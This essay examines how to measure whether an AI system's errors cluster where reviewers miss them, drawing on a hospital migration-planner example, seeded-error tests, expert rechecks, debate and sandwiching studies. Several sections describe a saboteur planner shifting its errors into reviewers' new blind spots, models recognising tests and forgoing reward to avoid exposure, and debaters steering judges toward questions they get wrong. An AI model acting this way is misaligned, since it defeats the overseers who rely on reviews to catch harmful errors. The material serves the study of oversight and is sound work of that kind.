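Whether an odd mistake stands out probably depends on where it appears. Reviewers may notice a strange entry in a dose table at once but miss a strange assumption about which patients the table covers. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, AI agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Bowkis and colleagues give a subtler example than the file name. AI models can sometimes tell from slight clues who wrote a text, so the style of a safety test could reveal that it is a test, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for that.

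### Alternatives to measuring the pattern

Even someone who accepts the first three premises might doubt that reviewers should spend time estimating error patterns. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader judging a string theory textbook, for instance, can work through its claims or look into its authors' reputations and the peer review behind it. In practice, most evaluation mixes the two. Reviewers usually have evidence that a colleague is acting in good faith, and Carlsmith expects such evidence to be harder to get for AI systems.

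Evidence about the process is most valuable where nobody can fill in an error table. Carlsmith calls it "cluelessness" when evaluators can't tell what to make of an AI's output. He worries most about "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle the question in time. Premise 4 is of little use there because it depends on somebody eventually being able to establish which outputs were wrong.

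However, good intentions don't prevent accidents. johnswentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that clients who couldn't do a piece of work themselves tend to get poor work, even without any deceit. In the comments, he describes how his uncle hired someone to write a simple app to track the customers of his septic business and got a mess. Another commenter replied that people outsource work successfully all the time, because checking it is often easier than doing it. The uncle's case supports both views, since he noticed that the app was slow and buggy but might not have noticed if it had silently dropped one customer in a hundred.

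How much reviewers should distrust AI work depends on their miss rate. Some readers of Bowkis and colleagues' paper plausibly think reviewers will trust such work less anyway. They expect people to know that errors are present, though not where, and so to be as cautious about millions of AI-written papers as they would be about thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. But distrusting all AI work equally is inefficient, because hospital reviewers who did so would keep double-checking for missing records, which they catch anyway, when they could be checking dose units.

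Engineers who test self-driving cars and similar machines raise another objection. They have methods for listing the situations that matter and measuring how many the tests have covered, so reviewers may be able to check more than Bowkis and colleagues suppose. But one proponent of this view concedes that the hardest problems remain wherever a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

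### When the reviewers change their checklist

The most serious objection to the argument concerns the words "in that fixed setting". Suppose two planners, C and D, both have the error table from the earlier example with three kinds of error. Each makes 10 errors in every 100 plans, and reviewers miss 5.4 of them. The hospital sees that most of the missed errors are wrong dose units and adds a dose check to the reviewers' checklist. Reviewers still have only an hour for each plan, so they spend less time looking for missing records.

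| Kind of error | Missed with old checklist | Missed with new checklist | C's errors, before and after | D's errors, before | D's errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | 10% | 70% | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 40% | 40% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong dose units | 80% | 10% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Undetected errors | | | 5.4, then 3.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

The hospital predicts from the old table that undetected errors will fall to 3.1 per 100 plans. This is correct for C, whose errors stay where they were. D's errors move to the new gap, so the hospital has more undetected errors than before the improvement. It could not have predicted this difference from the old tables, because C's and D's were identical.

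If D is a saboteur, its intent explains the move. Knowing that intent would have improved the hospital's forecast, but not its estimate of last month's losses. The same applies when the stakes rise or the hospital uses the planner for a different job.

D's errors could also shift for other reasons. Its developer might keep training it on reviewers' approvals, and the experiments with planted biases suggest that a few hundred training steps can be enough to shift its errors. Or D might read the checklist and take more care over the listed items and less over the rest. A shift in errors therefore doesn't prove sabotage, and the absence of a shift doesn't rule it out, because a saboteur that never learns of the new checklist can't respond to it.

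Defenders of the argument can reply that the hospital can measure how a planner responds to a change of review. It could give each planner a set of old migration tasks whose right answers it already knows. It tells the planner that reviewers will use the old checklist for a randomly chosen half of the tasks and the new checklist for the rest. For each planner, it then counts the undetected errors under the new checklist and subtracts the number it would expect if the mix of errors hadn't changed. The result is 0 for C and 3.0 for D. This test loosely resembles the definition of intent that Ward and colleagues propose, which depends on how an agent would adapt if the results of its actions changed. The hospital can use the result without settling what D wants.

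The measurement works only to the extent that the planner doesn't distinguish tests from real use. Carlsmith considers tests in which a model would earn more reward by revealing that it is willing to cheat. A model aiming only for a high score would cheat, but a saboteur with long-term aims could forgo the reward to avoid exposing itself. High stakes are also difficult to imitate because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, developers can't safely give an AI the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does.

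Intent also affects how far reviewers can extrapolate. Carlsmith suggests that if people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2 to estimate how well it will do on level 3. He adds that this doesn't work for an AI that deliberately manipulates the evidence. An honest planner's results may not carry over to level 3 either, but the planner isn't trying to make them misleading.

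Estimates can fail in a new setting even if nobody intends them to. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, their models were badly wrong about how many loans would default together. So the hospital needs to recheck its estimates after a major change, even if it is confident the planner means well.

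### Which questions people get wrong

A similar problem arises in AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person judges the smaller questions that decide the argument. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, warns that systematic human bias can make the result unsafe regardless of the details of the debate. He is particularly worried about safety research, which many organisations plan to automate under this sort of supervision, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

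One proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, although nobody knows which ones. In a debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. When both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many errors, wherever they fall.

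But the assumption gives no safety until its proponents specify what "all questions" means. It could mean the questions people normally face, or the ones the debaters put to the judge after training. Suppose a judge is wrong about 100 of 10,000 everyday questions, so ε is 1%. If training rewards the debaters for winning, they may learn to steer arguments towards those 100 questions. If half the questions they ask come from this group, the judge will be wrong half the time, although its error rate on everyday questions is still 1%.

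The size of the risk depends on how far the debaters can distort the mix of questions. If no question comes up more than *k* times as often in debates as in everyday use, then:

> judge's error rate in debates ≤ *k* × ε

If ε is 1%, the judge will be wrong at most 5% of the time when *k* is 5, but the formula guarantees nothing once *k* reaches 100. The factor *k* plays the same role as over-production in the earlier table of errors. Training the debaters to win could be enough to cause this, even if they intend no harm.

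A small ε can also make an honest debater lose. Questions about dose conversion might make up less than 1% of all the questions hospital reviewers judge. In a debate about a dose table, Bob could then overrule every relevant answer without exceeding his limit, and Alice would lose even if the table was right. A critic of the proposal raised this problem with an example from computer science.

Another critic asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions people would put to the judge have no known right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which researchers could compare with the judge's. To do this, they would need to know which distribution of questions to sample from, which is hard. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. Its proponent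 admitted that this method chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety. The resulting setting may be practical, but it isn't evidence that people's true error rate is below it.

Researchers can at least record the questions that trained debaters ask. They could then recheck a sample of the judge's answers to those questions instead of relying on a general test of the judge's reliability. Similarly, the hospital learns more by testing its reviewers on the planner's own plans than on typical ones.

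### Telling the causes of clustering apart

If the hospital finds that a planner's errors cluster in its reviewers' blind spots, it will want to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The planner and reviewers may struggle with the same tasks, or they may share assumptions, as when both rely on the same out-of-date drug manual. Training may have selected for errors that get approved, or the planner may be hiding its errors on purpose.

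A planner's training history can help show whether it has adapted to its reviewers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the AI judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different family of models. If the training judge is merely too generous, the gap between the two scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is adapting to the judge.

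A gap that doesn't grow is less informative, because the stronger judge can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that learned to fool both the judge used in training and a stronger one.

Changing the reviewers provides another clue. The predictions below are for causes acting alone, and in practice several may act together.

| Cause of clustering | New reviewers, but the planner neither knows about them nor trains on their verdicts | The planner learns about the new review or trains on its verdicts |
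|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | Errors stay on the hard tasks, and reviewers catch more only if they find those tasks easier | Errors don't move towards the new reviewers' blind spots |
| Selection by approval | Errors stay where they were, and reviewers with different blind spots catch many of them | Further training moves errors into the new blind spots |
| Shared training or assumptions | Errors stay where they were, and outsiders catch more than reviewers with the same background | Errors change little unless the shared assumptions do |
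| Intent | Errors stay where they were, since the planner has nothing to respond to | Errors can move at once, without further training, but may stay put in tests that the planner recognises |

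## Planting known errors to test reviewers

Before the hospital can look for a cause, it needs a miss rate, which it can't get from its files. It can get one by planting known errors, called seeded errors. If it plants 50 and reviewers catch 40, it knows they missed 10.

### From seeded errors to an estimate

The hospital could run such a test in five steps:

1. Collect plans that staff have already verified, for example by running them on copies of the records.
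2. Plant one serious error in each of 50 plans, and write down what kind of error it is and where it is.
3. Mix these plans with the planner's ordinary work, so that reviewers can't tell them apart.
4. Record which plans reviewers reject and which errors they give as the reason.
5. Withdraw any seeded plan that reviewers approve, before anyone carries it out.

The usual way to turn the results into an estimate comes from Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, who proposed it in the 1970s for working out how many bugs a program still contained. It assumes that reviewers catch the same share of the planner's own errors as of the seeded ones:

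> planner's total errors = planner's errors found ÷ share of seeded errors found

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 50 seeded errors and 20 of the planner's own. The formula gives 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 errors by the planner, of which reviewers missed 5.

But suppose reviewers miss 60% of the planner's own errors. The 20 they caught are then 40% of the total, so the planner made 50 errors and reviewers missed 30, six times the estimate. In both cases, the hospital would see that reviewers caught 40 of the 50 seeded errors and found 20 of the planner's own.

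| True miss rate on the planner's errors | Planner's total errors, if reviewers found 20 | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 5 |
| 40% | 33 | 13 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 |

Planting more errors would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it wouldn't solve this. With 50 planted errors, an observed catch rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%, which would put the number of missed errors between about 2 and 10. With 5,000, the hospital could narrow that range to almost exactly 5 and still be wrong if the true number is 30.

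Seeding is flawed because it measures the miss rate only on the experimenter's errors. Those errors can still serve as reference errors, which gives the hospital one of the two miss rates it needs to measure clustering. In the example, the excess miss rate is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points. Mills's formula assumes that this difference is zero, so the hospital can't use the formula to tell whether the planner's errors cluster.

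### Injected faults and real ones

Engineers use a similar method, called fault injection, to test systems in which one component checks another. They alter a program or its hardware so that it fails, then count how many of the failures the checker catches. Popov and Strigini argue that for faults in a program's design, this count may be a poor guide to how the system will perform in use. The altered program contains all its original faults plus the one the experimenter added. They write that the probability that the checker catches the added fault "may be totally unrelated" to the probability that it catches any of the original ones.

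Popov and Strigini also reject using the measured catch rate to rank products. Many engineers still trust it for this, even though they accept that the rate itself may be wrong. But each product has its own faults, which may or may not resemble the injected ones, so the best product could come last in the test. Similarly, one team of hospital reviewers might catch more seeded errors than another but fewer of the planner's, if most of the seeded errors are missing records and most of the planner's are wrong dose units.

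They contrast this with tests for damage from cosmic rays, which can disturb a computer's circuits. Engineers expose the computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use, with the same mix of particles hitting the same parts. Faults then happen more often, but there is no reason to expect different kinds of fault, so the checker should catch the same share in normal use. This reasoning fails if the beam is so strong that a second fault arrives before the system has dealt with the first. Engineers can check for that by measuring how often faults occur and how long the system takes to respond.

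Software testers often inject faults by making small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. They call the altered programs mutants and count how many their tests catch. Sets of tests that catch more mutants tend to catch more real faults, partly because larger sets catch more of both. Some real faults, such as an unsuitable algorithm, don't resemble any mutant that the usual tools produce.

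Popov and Strigini still see two uses for injected faults: engineers can find and repair weaknesses in a checker, and an assessor can reject any product that fails to cope with a basic set of faults. The hospital could use planted errors in the same ways. If reviewers miss half of the obvious errors planted in a pilot, the hospital has a problem whatever the planner's errors are like, but catching all of them wouldn't show that the reviewers would catch the planner's.

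### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have run several of these tests on human reviewers. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, reported a trial that used a paper altered to contain eight weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports commented on an average of two of them. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

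The trial with nine planted major errors, mentioned earlier, used three papers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal took published reports of medical trials, removed the authors' names and other identifying details, and added the errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about failures of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and, on average, missed about 67% to 71% of the major errors. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that across several studies of this type, no reviewer found every planted error and some found none.

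These figures are shares of errors missed, which can differ greatly from the share of faulty papers approved. In the earlier trial with ten planted major errors, reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* missed about two-thirds of the errors, but only about 7% of the reviewers recommended acceptance. A reviewer needs to notice only one serious error to reject a paper. If a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each of ten errors, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten is less than 2%. If the paper has only one such error, the chance of missing it is 67%. The hospital should therefore plant one error per plan, unless its planner usually makes several.

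The trials also had no reason to use the mix of errors that authors really make. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes five papers prepared for neurology residents, each with ten planted errors. The researchers created the errors by breaking published reporting guidelines, and chose them to cover a curriculum in statistics and research methods. This suits a course, because students need to practise every topic, but a reviewer's score then weights each topic by its share of the curriculum rather than by how often authors get it wrong.

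There is less evidence about errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of medical trials. Reviewers in the planted-error trials did better, finding a quarter to a third of the errors. But leaving something out of a report is a different kind of fault from using the wrong method, for example, so the comparison can't show that unplanted errors are harder to find.

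### Errors planted in AI models' answers

AI reviewers are easier to test this way because an experimenter can show the same reviewer thousands of answers. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models that developers were using at the time to grade other models' answers. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five, answered a set of questions and then rewrote its answers to include errors of 22 kinds. Graduate students checked every rewritten answer. The final set had 1,884 answers with errors and 516 with harmless changes, such as a paraphrase.

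In the simplest test, the grader gave each answer a score without explaining it. The researchers counted an error as missed if the altered answer scored no lower than the original. By this measure, GPT-4-Turbo missed 58% of the errors overall, but the share varied enormously by kind:

| Planted error | Share missed by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|
| Wrong units | 14% |
| Wrong formula | 17% |
| Mistake in a calculation | 19% |
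| Wrong final answer after correct working | 44% |
| Statement replaced by its opposite | 57% |
| Wrong number in a factual answer | 70% |
| Misspelling | 89% |
| Essential fact removed | 94% |
| False assumption about the request | 95% |

As in the railway experiment, the overall figure depends on the mix of errors. If 80% of a planner's errors were wrong units and the rest false assumptions, this grader would miss about 30% of them. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss about 79%.

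These figures describe a grader from 2024, GPT-4-Turbo, which also wrote the answers and planted the errors. Errors it planted itself may be unusually easy or hard for it to detect. Graders asked for an explanation sometimes mentioned the error but left the score unchanged, so some of the misses were failures of judgement rather than detection.

Harmless changes are useful because a reviewer can get a low miss rate by rejecting almost everything. In another test, Doddapaneni and colleagues gave each grader the original answer to compare with the altered one, and counted a miss only if the altered answer received full marks. Meta's Llama 3 70B missed between 1% and 5% of the errors, depending on the type of task, and seemed to be the best grader. But it gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes. The hospital should likewise check how many sound plans its reviewers send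 back.

### Planted errors beside a model's own

To find out whether seeded errors are a good substitute for the errors AI models make on their own, researchers have to compare the two. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains both kinds. In the programming collection, GPT-4 planted a subtle bug in working programs, and the researchers ran tests to confirm that each program failed. The medical collection contains GPT-4's answers to difficult exam questions, most of which it got wrong.

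Experts labelled 98% of the programs with planted bugs as faulty, while a single clinician labelled only 44% of the flawed medical answers as flawed. The difference can't be attributed to planting alone, because one task was programming and the other medicine. Programmers who called a program faulty also had to supply a test case that it failed, which would have exposed many false suspicions, and the researchers had picked medical questions that were hard for GPT-4. A fair comparison would use planted and natural errors in the same subject, with the same reviewers.

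Other parts of *FindTheFlaws* show that people can be good at spotting an AI model's own errors. In model-written arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, experts correctly labelled 82% to 90% of the flawed sentences. However, Recchia and colleagues counted a sentence as flawed only if at least two experts objected to it, and left out sentences that only one expert objected to. For surgery, this removed 479 sentences and kept 598 flawed ones. Some of the 479 were probably fine, but others may have contained errors that one expert noticed and another missed. Leaving those out would make natural errors seem easier to catch than they are.

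Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. For the science collection, specialists, most of whom had doctorates, revised the planted errors to fool readers without expert training. An updated version of the study, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), tested models released in 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best model correctly described 80% of GPT-4's own medical errors but only 69% of the planted science errors. This comparison also mixes subjects, and some of the shortfall in science comes from disagreement about where a solution first goes wrong. Even when o3 saw the correct solution beside the flawed one, it agreed with the specialists about the first error only 79% of the time. So the hospital can't assume that planting errors always makes reviewers look better than they are, because errors designed to be hard to find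 could make them look worse.

The collections also show why the hospital should record the reasons for each rejection. In one task, programmers read AI-written arguments about whether a program worked. They recognised 92% of the arguments that reached the wrong conclusion, but their account of the problem matched another expert's in only 60% of cases, as judged by an AI model. For arguments that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, the figure was 26%. In some mismatches, the two experts may have noticed different real problems. But a reviewer who rejects a seeded plan because of its layout hasn't caught the dose error, and if the hospital counts that as a success, it will overestimate its reviewers.

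For a 2024 study of models that write critiques of code, an OpenAI team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code, then used the results to train the critics, as Recchia and colleagues explain. The team also compared the inserted bugs with naturally occurring ones. Popov and Strigini call for more comparisons of this type. They accept that engineering methods based on wrong assumptions are sometimes accurate enough, but think only checks against real use can show when.

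### Using the planner's own errors

The hospital could collect more of the planner's natural errors by having it redo 1,000 old migration tasks whose right answers are already known. If the planner gets 10% wrong, the hospital has 100 faulty plans to add to the reviewers' queue and doesn't have to invent any errors. The reviewers must not have worked on the old migrations, and the old tasks have to resemble the current ones. The planner might also behave differently if it recognises an old task as a test.

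If that is too expensive, the hospital could reuse errors that reviewers have already caught in the planner's work, but these would underrepresent the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss. In the earlier example with three kinds of error, half of the planner's errors are wrong dose units, but these make up only 22% of the errors reviewers catch, because reviewers miss most of them. If the hospital planted copies of the caught errors, it would measure a miss rate of 37%, although reviewers miss 54% of the planner's errors overall. The planted faults in the railway experiment probably had a similar bias, since the experimenters took them from faults that somebody had noticed at real contractors.

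The hospital can correct much of this bias by planting enough errors of each kind and applying Mills's formula to each kind separately. Suppose the planner makes 100 errors with the same mix, and the hospital plants 50 errors of each kind:

| Kind of error | Seeded errors caught | Planner's errors found | Estimated total by planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | 45 of 50 | 18 | 20 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 30 of 50 | 18 | 30 |
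| Wrong dose units | 10 of 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Sum of the three estimates | | 46 | 100 |
| One estimate from the combined counts | 85 of 150 | 46 | 81 |

From the combined counts, the hospital would conclude that the planner made 81 errors and reviewers missed 35. Estimating each kind of error separately gives the true figures, 100 and 54. This method uses the same weighting by kind as the earlier formula, but the hospital infers the planner's mix of errors from what reviewers caught. If stronger experts recheck a sample of approved plans, the hospital can use the mix they find instead.

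Separate estimates are least reliable for the kinds of error that reviewers miss most often. Suppose reviewers catch only 1 of the 50 seeded dose errors. Each dose error they find in the planner's work then counts as 50, so the estimated total for that kind is 0, 50 or 100 depending on whether they find none, one or two. If they catch none of the seeded dose errors, the formula would divide by zero. The hospital would still know that it had found a serious blind spot, and could bring in a pharmacist without waiting for a better estimate.

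The method also can't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Even within one kind, the planner's errors may be more convincing than the seeded ones. A clerk planting a dose error might change milligrams to grams in one row, whereas the planner might make the same change in every row, so that none looks out of place. Both are wrong dose units, but the second error is probably much harder to notice. The hospital can reduce this problem by basing seeded errors on real examples and dividing errors into narrower kinds, but it will then need more seeded errors to get a reliable miss rate for each kind.

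The planted errors must also match the planner's errors in severity. A tenfold overdose is easier to notice than a 10% overdose and does more harm. If all the planted dose errors are tenfold and most of the planner's are small, the hospital will underestimate how often reviewers miss the planner's errors and overestimate the harm each one does. It should plant errors of several sizes and report the miss rate for each size.

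### How many errors to plant

Planting errors can change the behaviour the hospital is trying to measure. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. They miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It happens partly because people who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there.

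The effect could be smaller for hospital reviewers, who spend an hour reading a migration plan rather than glancing at an X-ray. Even so, a test with many seeded errors could make them more alert than they are in ordinary work. If 10 of the planner's 100 plans are wrong, adding 50 seeded plans raises the share of wrong plans in the queue from 10% to 40%. Adding 5 raises it only to 14%, but at that rate the hospital would have to review 1,000 of the planner's plans to use 50 seeded ones.

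The problem gets worse as planners improve. If 1 plan in 100 is wrong, adding 5 seeded plans makes errors nearly six times as common. The reviewers might catch most errors of both kinds during the test, then go back to missing them when it ends. To check for this, the hospital could plant 2 errors per 100 plans in some randomly chosen weeks and 10 in others. If reviewers catch a larger share in the weeks with more seeded errors, the test is making them more vigilant. They may also reject more sound plans in those weeks, since people who expect errors are quicker to suspect one.

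Knowing about the test could also affect how reviewers perform. In the trial that Godlee reported, one group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study. The combined average for this group and an otherwise identical group that did know was 1.9 weaknesses found, while the averages for the other groups ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. Knowing about the study seems to have made little difference. But each reviewer saw only one altered paper, whereas hospital reviewers who keep finding planted errors may start to look for more.

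A hospital that wants better reviews, rather than an accurate measurement, could plant errors permanently to keep its reviewers alert. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage partly for this reason. The miss rate the hospital measured would then apply only for as long as it kept planting errors.

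## Having stronger experts recheck what reviewers passed

Seeded errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes the experimenter planted. To measure how well reviewers catch the planner's own errors, the hospital needs someone who can find the ones they missed. In a held-out expert review, stronger reviewers recheck a sample of plans that ordinary reviewers have already judged. The stronger reviewers may have more knowledge, more time or better tools. For example, the hospital might use a pharmacist, or give an engineer a whole day and a copy of the records.

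"Held-out" means nobody uses the experts' verdicts to train the planner or to decide which plans count as approved. If the developer trained the planner on those verdicts, its errors could come to cluster in the experts' blind spots too. The hospital should still correct any error the experts find before it harms a patient, but the hospital counts that error as one its reviewers missed.

### Sampling approved and rejected plans

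Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 of the planner's plans, rejecting 120 and approving 880. The hospital randomly picks 60 of the rejected plans and 88 of the approved ones, mixes them, and gives them to experts without the reviewers' verdicts. Experts who knew the verdicts might read an approved plan less carefully, or keep searching a rejected one until they found a fault.

| | All plans | Plans rechecked | Errors experts find | Estimated errors in all plans |
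|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 120 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Approved | 880 | 88 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 148 | 58 | 180 |

The experts rechecked half of the rejected plans and confirmed 50 errors, so reviewers caught about 100. They rechecked only a tenth of the approved plans and found 8 errors, so reviewers missed about 80. The estimated miss rate is 80 ÷ 180, or 44%. If the hospital divided 8 by 58 without scaling up the two groups, it would get 14%, which is far too low because rejected plans were five times as likely as approved ones to be rechecked.

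The estimate of 44% is rough, mainly because it depends on only 8 missed errors. If experts find 8 errors in 88 randomly chosen approved plans, the true share of approved plans that are wrong could plausibly be from 5% to 17%, or about 40 to 150 missed errors. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 29% to 61%.

Narrowing this range takes a lot of expert time because most approved plans are sound. If each recheck takes a day, the experts spend 80 days on sound plans to find 8 errors. If only 1% of approved plans were wrong, they would have to recheck about 800 to find 8 errors, and a sample of 88 would contain none about 40% of the time. Even if the experts found no errors in a sample of 88, there could still be around 30 among the 880 approved plans.

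The hospital can use its experts' time better by rechecking a larger share of the plans most likely to contain missed errors, such as those that convert drug doses. It then has to scale up the number of errors found in each group separately, as it did for rejected and approved plans.

### Partial verification in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure a diagnostic test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test flags (one minus the miss rate). They need a definitive test to find out who has the disease, but it may be costly or invasive, so doctors often give it mainly to patients whom the first test flagged. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the result partial verification bias. It makes the first test look more sensitive than it is, just as the unscaled figure of 14% makes the hospital's reviewers look better than they are.

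The usual correction comes from a 1983 paper by the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it takes the proportion with the disease among people who had the definitive test and applies it to those who didn't. With a single screening test, researchers do this separately for people the test flagged and people it cleared. The hospital's calculation follows the same steps.

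*Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* applies the method. Researchers screened 290 participants, then planned follow-up assessments for all 85 who screened as at risk and the first 92 who screened as low risk. They used the correction to estimate outcomes for the other 113.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same screening result, those who had the definitive test resemble those who didn't. Random sampling makes this true on average. But if the hospital's experts chose the approved plans that looked most suspicious, they would probably find more errors than in a random sample, and the hospital would overestimate the miss rate.

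Random sampling doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, notes that researchers can in principle calculate a corrected estimate if even one person who tested negative also gets the definitive test. But it found that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, the medical equivalent of missed errors.

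A related bias arises if flagged and cleared patients get different definitive tests. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, the standard test for a clot. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results with a better test than negative ones makes the test being studied look more accurate than it is. The hospital would make this mistake if its experts spent a day on each rejected plan but skimmed the approved ones.

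### Putting reference errors through the same procedure

To find out whether the planner's errors cluster in the reviewers' blind spots, the hospital also needs a miss rate for reference errors. It has to send plans written by engineers, or by an earlier AI model, for the same tasks to the same reviewers and then to the same experts. All the plans should share one format so that nobody can tell who wrote them. No reviewer should see two plans for the same task, since seeing the first might help them review the second.

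Suppose reviewers reject 150 of the engineers' 1,000 plans and approve 850. Experts recheck 75 of the rejected plans and confirm 70 errors, then recheck 85 of the approved plans and find 6 errors. Scaled up to all 1,000 plans, reviewers caught an estimated 140 errors and missed 60, a miss rate of 30%. The planner's excess miss rate is therefore about 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to 38, so the hospital can't tell whether the planner's errors cluster. It would need about five times as many rechecks to reduce the margin of error from 23 points to 10.

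Experts often examine AI work more thoroughly than the human work beside it, which rules out this comparison. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 AI proofs without knowing which system had written it. At least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. The referees often noticed that a proof set out the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

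A hurried reader could easily miss a gap like that. But the experiment can't show whether reviewers miss AI errors more often than human ones, because the specialists were the first to judge the AI proofs. Each human proof had only one referee, suggested by its author, and some authors revised their proofs in response.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. It checks an AI grader's marks against experts' marks on proofs by several AI models. The grader, which runs on OpenAI's o3, made errors on 28.9% of o3's own proofs and 23.3% of those by Google's Gemini. These errors include marks that were too low as well as too high, so the gap isn't an excess miss rate. To calculate one, the researchers would have to take only the proofs that experts considered wrong and compare what share of each model's proofs the grader had passed.

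### Sandwiching

Experts have a similar role in a type of experiment called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who score the results only at the end. The non-experts represent future people who have to supervise an AI system that is better than everyone at its job, except that in the experiment the experts can tell them what they missed.

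One critic of the proposal doubted that non-experts would find a general way to succeed. He pointed out that people who know no law have been hiring lawyers for centuries, yet he still expected a client who knew the law to get a better contract.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified experiment using existing answer keys instead of experts. Five people answered 100 difficult exam questions, and another five answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Both groups could talk to an AI model that often made mistakes. The researchers left out one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help and so didn't need the model's knowledge. With the model's help, the rest scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model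 alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested that participants may have earned their scores on the exam questions by answering what they already knew and copying the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those questions and on the rest. This strategy would score 40% + (60% × 70%) = 82%, well above the model's 70%, even if the person noticed none of the model's mistakes on the other 60%. The advantage would disappear once the model could answer everything the person knew.

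In the exam data, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat with a stronger model, but not in the story task, where people had no prior knowledge to use. This evidence is only suggestive, because people probably also send more messages when a question is hard. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gains.

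They also ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four hard questions, choosing between two answers with help from GPT-3.5. Those who only chatted with the model got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% it scored alone. Those who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

In the second, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%, which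 was not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all of them.

On average, people's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Experts examined the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

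People with the same accuracy score can have very different miss rates. Someone who accepted all 48 answers would score 75% and miss every error. Someone who rejected 4 of the 12 wrong answers and 4 of the 36 right ones would also score 75%, but have a miss rate of 67%. So Bowman and colleagues' 10-point gain in accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes people caught.

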